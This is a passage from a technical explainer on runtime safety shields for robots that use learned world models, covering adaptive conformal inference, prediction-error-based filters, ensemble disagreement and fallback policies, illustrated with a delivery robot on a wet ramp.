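The proof takes only a few lines. Over T steps, the level changes by γ times the difference between αT, the intended number of misses, and the actual number. But the level can't go far. Once it drops below zero, the circle includes everything, so the next step can't be a miss and the level rises again. Once it exceeds one, the circle is empty, so the next step is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the share of misses differs from the target by at most

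(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If the level starts at the target of 0.2, the bound after 500 steps is 0.85/25 = 0.034, so the robot has between 83 and 117 misses. The argument doesn't depend on the robot, the ramp or the quality of the model. A worse model makes the circles wider, but the share of misses stays about the same.

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the level swing more, so Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. With that value the bound after 500 steps is 0.32, which is almost useless, although the method may do much better in practice. They tested it on forecasts of how much share prices would vary, with a target of 10% misses. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals with a fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed about as close to the target as independent random misses would have.

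A rule can have a good error rate without making good predictions. For example, a rule that drew an infinite circle on four steps out of five and no circle on the fifth would miss exactly 20% of the time, but the engineer would learn nothing from it.

### A filter driven by prediction error

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built adaptive conformal inference into a shield for robots that see through cameras. Their world model compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A learned function gives each latent state a safety value, which is the smallest safety margin the robot would encounter from then on if it followed the safest available policy. Higher values are safer, the reverse of the risk estimates used so far, and a negative value means that failure is unavoidable according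 to the model.

An ordinary filter of this type passes an action if the predicted next state has a safety value above a threshold, and otherwise hands control to a learned safety policy. Cao and Bansal's filter adds three operations at each step:

- It measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one inferred from the new image.
- It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn the record of these distances into a radius, up to a fixed maximum.
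- It searches the region within that radius of the next predicted state for the lowest safety value, and compares that value with the threshold.

When the model predicts well, the region is small and the filter rarely intervenes. The filter starts with the maximum radius because it has no record of errors yet.

They first tested it on a simulated car that steers around obstacles. The model learned from 1,500 runs on an ordinary floor, and the test added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. They compared four filters that differ in what makes them more cautious.

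| Filter | Reason for becoming more cautious | Result in the slippery zone |
|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | none | collision |
| UNISafe | disagreement among an ensemble of predictors | collision |
| ACoFi | a drop from one safety estimate to the next | collision |
| The new filter | distance between predicted and observed latent states | avoided the obstacle |

UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit the obstacle, and was no higher inside the zone than outside it. That is unsurprising because all the predictors had learned the same speed from the same runs.

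ACoFi's score also stayed low. ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), compares the safety value expected from an action with an updated value one step later, and raises the filter's threshold if the updated value is lower. In the slippery zone the score was zero for several steps because the computed safety value was rising. The expected and updated values both came from a value function trained on the wrong speed, so comparing them didn't reveal that the car was heading for the obstacle.

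This was a single illustrative run, and ACoFi had done better in its designers' own tests. In one navigation task with 1,000 steps per run, a fixed threshold left about 140 steps with a safety value below the limit, and ACoFi reduced this to between 20 and 54, depending on the target error rate. The learned value function determined which steps counted as unsafe, so if it was wrong about the real danger, the improvement could be smaller than it looks. Filtering also greatly reduced how often the robot reached its goal, from about six times per run to about once.

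### Why agreement is weak evidence

Ensemble disagreement is a popular warning signal because it needs no new observations. An engineer trains several networks on the same data and treats a prediction as doubtful if the networks disagree on it. Like ranking models by log score, this only compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure how far all of them are from the truth.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a further problem when a model predicts many steps ahead. They trained Dreamer-type world models five times on each of four simulated movement tasks, together with ensembles of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They picked some starting states where the networks agreed and others where they disagreed. From each, they had the model imagine 50 steps without new images, then carried out the same actions in the simulator.

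For the unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of the familiar ones, even as the gap between the imagined and real body positions kept growing. The imagined runs had drifted towards situations that were common in training, where all five networks agreed, but the real robot was not in those situations. The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. For comparison, Berger and colleagues looked at a model that worked directly with positions and speeds, and its uncertainty rose along with its errors.

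This matters for a shield because its safety values come from long imagined runs. The same experiment supports Cao and Bansal's choice of signal. When the model received a new image at every step, its errors stayed small, or shrank if they had been large.

Berger and colleagues call the drift an observation rather than a definitive finding, and they tested only one family of models. Their results suggest that disagreement among the networks helps identify an unfamiliar starting state. But they used disagreement to choose the unfamiliar states, so they could not have found cases like the slippery zone, where the networks agree from the start and are all wrong.

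### A vase and a tomato

In Cao and Bansal's second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They counted successes, failures and incompletions, which were episodes that ended with neither. When the model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others.

They then made the model worse, either by changing the length of its time step or by giving it old images. The new filter still had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi, but more of its runs ended incomplete than before. The filter stopped the arm in time, but the arm's ordinary controller had not been trained to continue after an interruption and often failed to finish the task.

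UNISafe had even fewer failures under these conditions. However, it treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, and it flagged so many in this more complicated task that the arm frequently stalled. A comparison of failures alone would favor UNISafe because it would leave out these stalls. Cao and Bansal argue that an incompletion does less harm than a failure, because a paused arm can resume but a toppled vase is irreversible. That is reasonable for an arm above a shelf, but a delivery robot that stops halfway up a wet ramp may slide back down.

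The hardware test used a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions, then replayed all 120 with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A filter could prevent a failure by intervening in time, or spoil a successful throw by intervening needlessly.

Under ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures, but LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but well within the 67 available.

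These results are a good reason to measure prediction error directly, though the replays favored UNISafe. The arm followed a recorded sequence regardless of what had happened before, so it could not stall as it had in the simulation.

### From prediction errors to falls

Adaptive conformal inference bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. That rate can be very different from how often the robot falls, which is what a shield's customer wants to know. In an empty hall, an error larger than the radius is harmless. The robot can also fall when the error stays within the radius if the learned safety values are wrong, because the filter uses the worst of several such values.

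The robot could also predict its position well all the way through the hall and be wrong only while it is falling. If a fall takes half a second, it occupies five steps, or 1% of a 500-step trip, which is well under the 117 misses the bound allows.

The correction also comes only after the first error, whatever the setting. Starting from a level of 0.2, there may be up to five misses in a row before the level reaches zero and the circle includes everything. On the ramp, the entire fall takes five steps. A larger step size would bring the level to zero sooner.

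Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a search too far from the predicted state would consider latent states that correspond to nothing physically possible. The cap weakens the guarantee further, since the proof for arbitrary data needs a set that can grow to include everything. With a cap, a large enough change in the floor could produce a miss at every step.

To restore a guarantee, they set the cap from recorded runs and assume the new run is exchangeable with those runs. With their settings for the simulated arm, the theorem limits misses to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.034, or about 33%, of 500 steps, with 95% probability. For the real arm, they calibrated with only 30 runs and looser settings, so the limit rises to 48%, with only 75% probability. A newly slippery floor violates the exchangeability assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the situation the filter is meant for. As Cao and Bansal point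 out, the filter's own interventions can also violate it if the recorded runs contain no recoveries. They describe their method as "reactive" and say it provides no formal safety guarantees.

A hazard that the latent state omits may produce no prediction error. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a world model on images of a ball in a maze with a movable block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The latent states were almost identical within each pair, and a filter that used them classified both scenes the same way every time. If the prediction and the observation both omit the block, comparing them gives no warning until the ball hits it.

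With a threshold set in advance from recorded data, the same filter let through only about 2% of dangerous pushes overall, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels lowered the 15% to 3%, and its filter also refused about half as many safe pushes. For the ramp, the engineer should therefore check that the latent state represents water before she relies on any signal computed from it.

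### Estimating the grip

If the engineer knows which properties of the robot or its surroundings might change, the shield can estimate them while it runs. In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) designed a shield for robots whose mass, friction or other hidden parameters differ from one episode to the next. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand. It keeps refitting the weights to the movements observed so far, so its predictions adjust when, for example, the floor is slippery.

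Near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the robot's policy and predicts the result of each. It subtracts a conformal margin for prediction error from the predicted distance to the obstacle, and allows an action only if the remainder is large enough. If no sampled action passes, it picks the one with the least bad predicted result.

The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps, which is closer to what the customer wants, by

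δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε is the share of steps on which no action passes. With δ at 2%, as in the experiments, and ε at 5%, the bound is 6.9%. Even if ε is zero, it still allows 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000.

The proof assumes that the hidden parameter stays constant within an episode, that the distance to an obstacle changes smoothly with the state, that the state includes the positions of obstacles, and that the shield samples enough actions to find a safe one if one exists. For the first 100 steps, the shield only collects data and applies no conformal margin. On the ramp, those steps would be the first ten seconds of a trip. The grip also changes when the robot leaves the dry hall.

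Kwon and colleagues argue that a constant parameter makes the data within an episode exchangeable. This is doubtful because each position depends on the one before, and Huriot and colleagues state that the states and actions in a trajectory are not exchangeable. The long-run result can still hold without exchangeability. A step is unsafe only if the prediction error exceeds the margin or no action is acceptable. Adaptive conformal inference without a cap keeps the share of such errors near δ for any data, so the share of unsafe steps is at most about δ + ε. The engineer still has no bound on ε, which may rise sharply when the predictions are bad and the margin grows.

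In simulation, the method had fewer violations than most of the alternatives and kept a competitive reward, even with parameters outside the training range and extra obstacles. The alternatives received the true hidden parameters, while Kwon and colleagues' shield had to infer them. The tests don't show how the method would perform if the danger came from something the learned functions can't represent, such as a person who steps in front of the robot.

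### A fallback that works without the model

All these methods depend on what happens after the shield says no. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, make this dependence explicit. They apply the same kind of update to the harm that decisions cause instead of to prediction errors:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − loss_t),

where λ sets how bold the decisions are, η is the step size and ε is now the target for average loss. For any sequence of events, the average loss ends up at or below the target, on one condition. Some setting of λ must be cautious enough to bring the average loss within the target after a limited number of steps. A prediction set always satisfies the corresponding condition, because it can include everything. With actions, there may be no safe choice.

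On the ramp, waiting at the bottom is safe because the robot can't fall off from there. Suppose the shield uses Model A, which estimates the risk of a fall on a wet ramp at 0.01, and permits a trip if the estimate is at most λ. The engineer accepts one fall per 1,000 trips, including blocked trips, and sets both the starting value of λ and the step size to 0.01. A fall lowers λ by almost 0.01, so the shield then blocks trips on the wet ramp. Each trip without a fall raises λ by 0.00001. The theorem guarantees at most two falls in the first 1,000 trips, in any weather, even though Model A's estimate is 50 times too low.

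Unfortunately, the rule also lets the robot fall as often as the allowance permits, about once in every 1,000 trips, for as long as it operates. After a fall, the shield keeps the wet ramp closed for about 800 trips on average, then reopens it because λ has recovered. That rate would be too high if the falls caused injuries, though it may be acceptable if they only dent parcels.

The guarantee held even with a very bad model because waiting at the bottom is safe whatever the model predicts. In Cao and Bansal's experiments, the fallback is a safety policy trained inside the same world model whose predictions the filter can't fully rely on. Prediction errors make the filter switch to this policy earlier, but they don't change what the policy does afterwards. Huriot and colleagues likewise describe their fallback as the safest policy available, but don't certify it as safe.

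The shield must also hand over to the fallback in time. Mootz and colleagues define a recoverable set, the states from which the fallback avoids failure and ends in a condition that it can maintain forever. They prove that a robot in this set stays in it if the shield hands over to the fallback. In their ball experiments, the fallback was to brake, and it brought the ball to rest with no later contact in all 2,500 runs that they checked. With that fallback and the separate safety encoder, the share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter.

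Braking is less dependable on a wet slope. The robot has a safe fallback at the bottom, but it gets evidence about the ramp's grip only by climbing, and by halfway up it may have lost that fallback. The engineer could make it creep over the first half metre and let it continue only if its prediction errors stay small. She would have to establish, by argument or testing, that sliding back from that stretch does no damage and that the rest of the ramp is no more slippery.

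Without a fallback that works independently of the model, the shield can only pick the action that looks least dangerous. If every available action leads to a fall with a probability of at least 0.3, no rule for switching between them can bring that probability below 0.3. The engineer can still promise a long-run limit on prediction errors, as long as she doesn't cap the radius. She can also test the robot and its adaptive shield together and report an upper limit on falls for the conditions of the test. For that test, she should clear the shield's record of errors before every trip so that each trip tests the same system.
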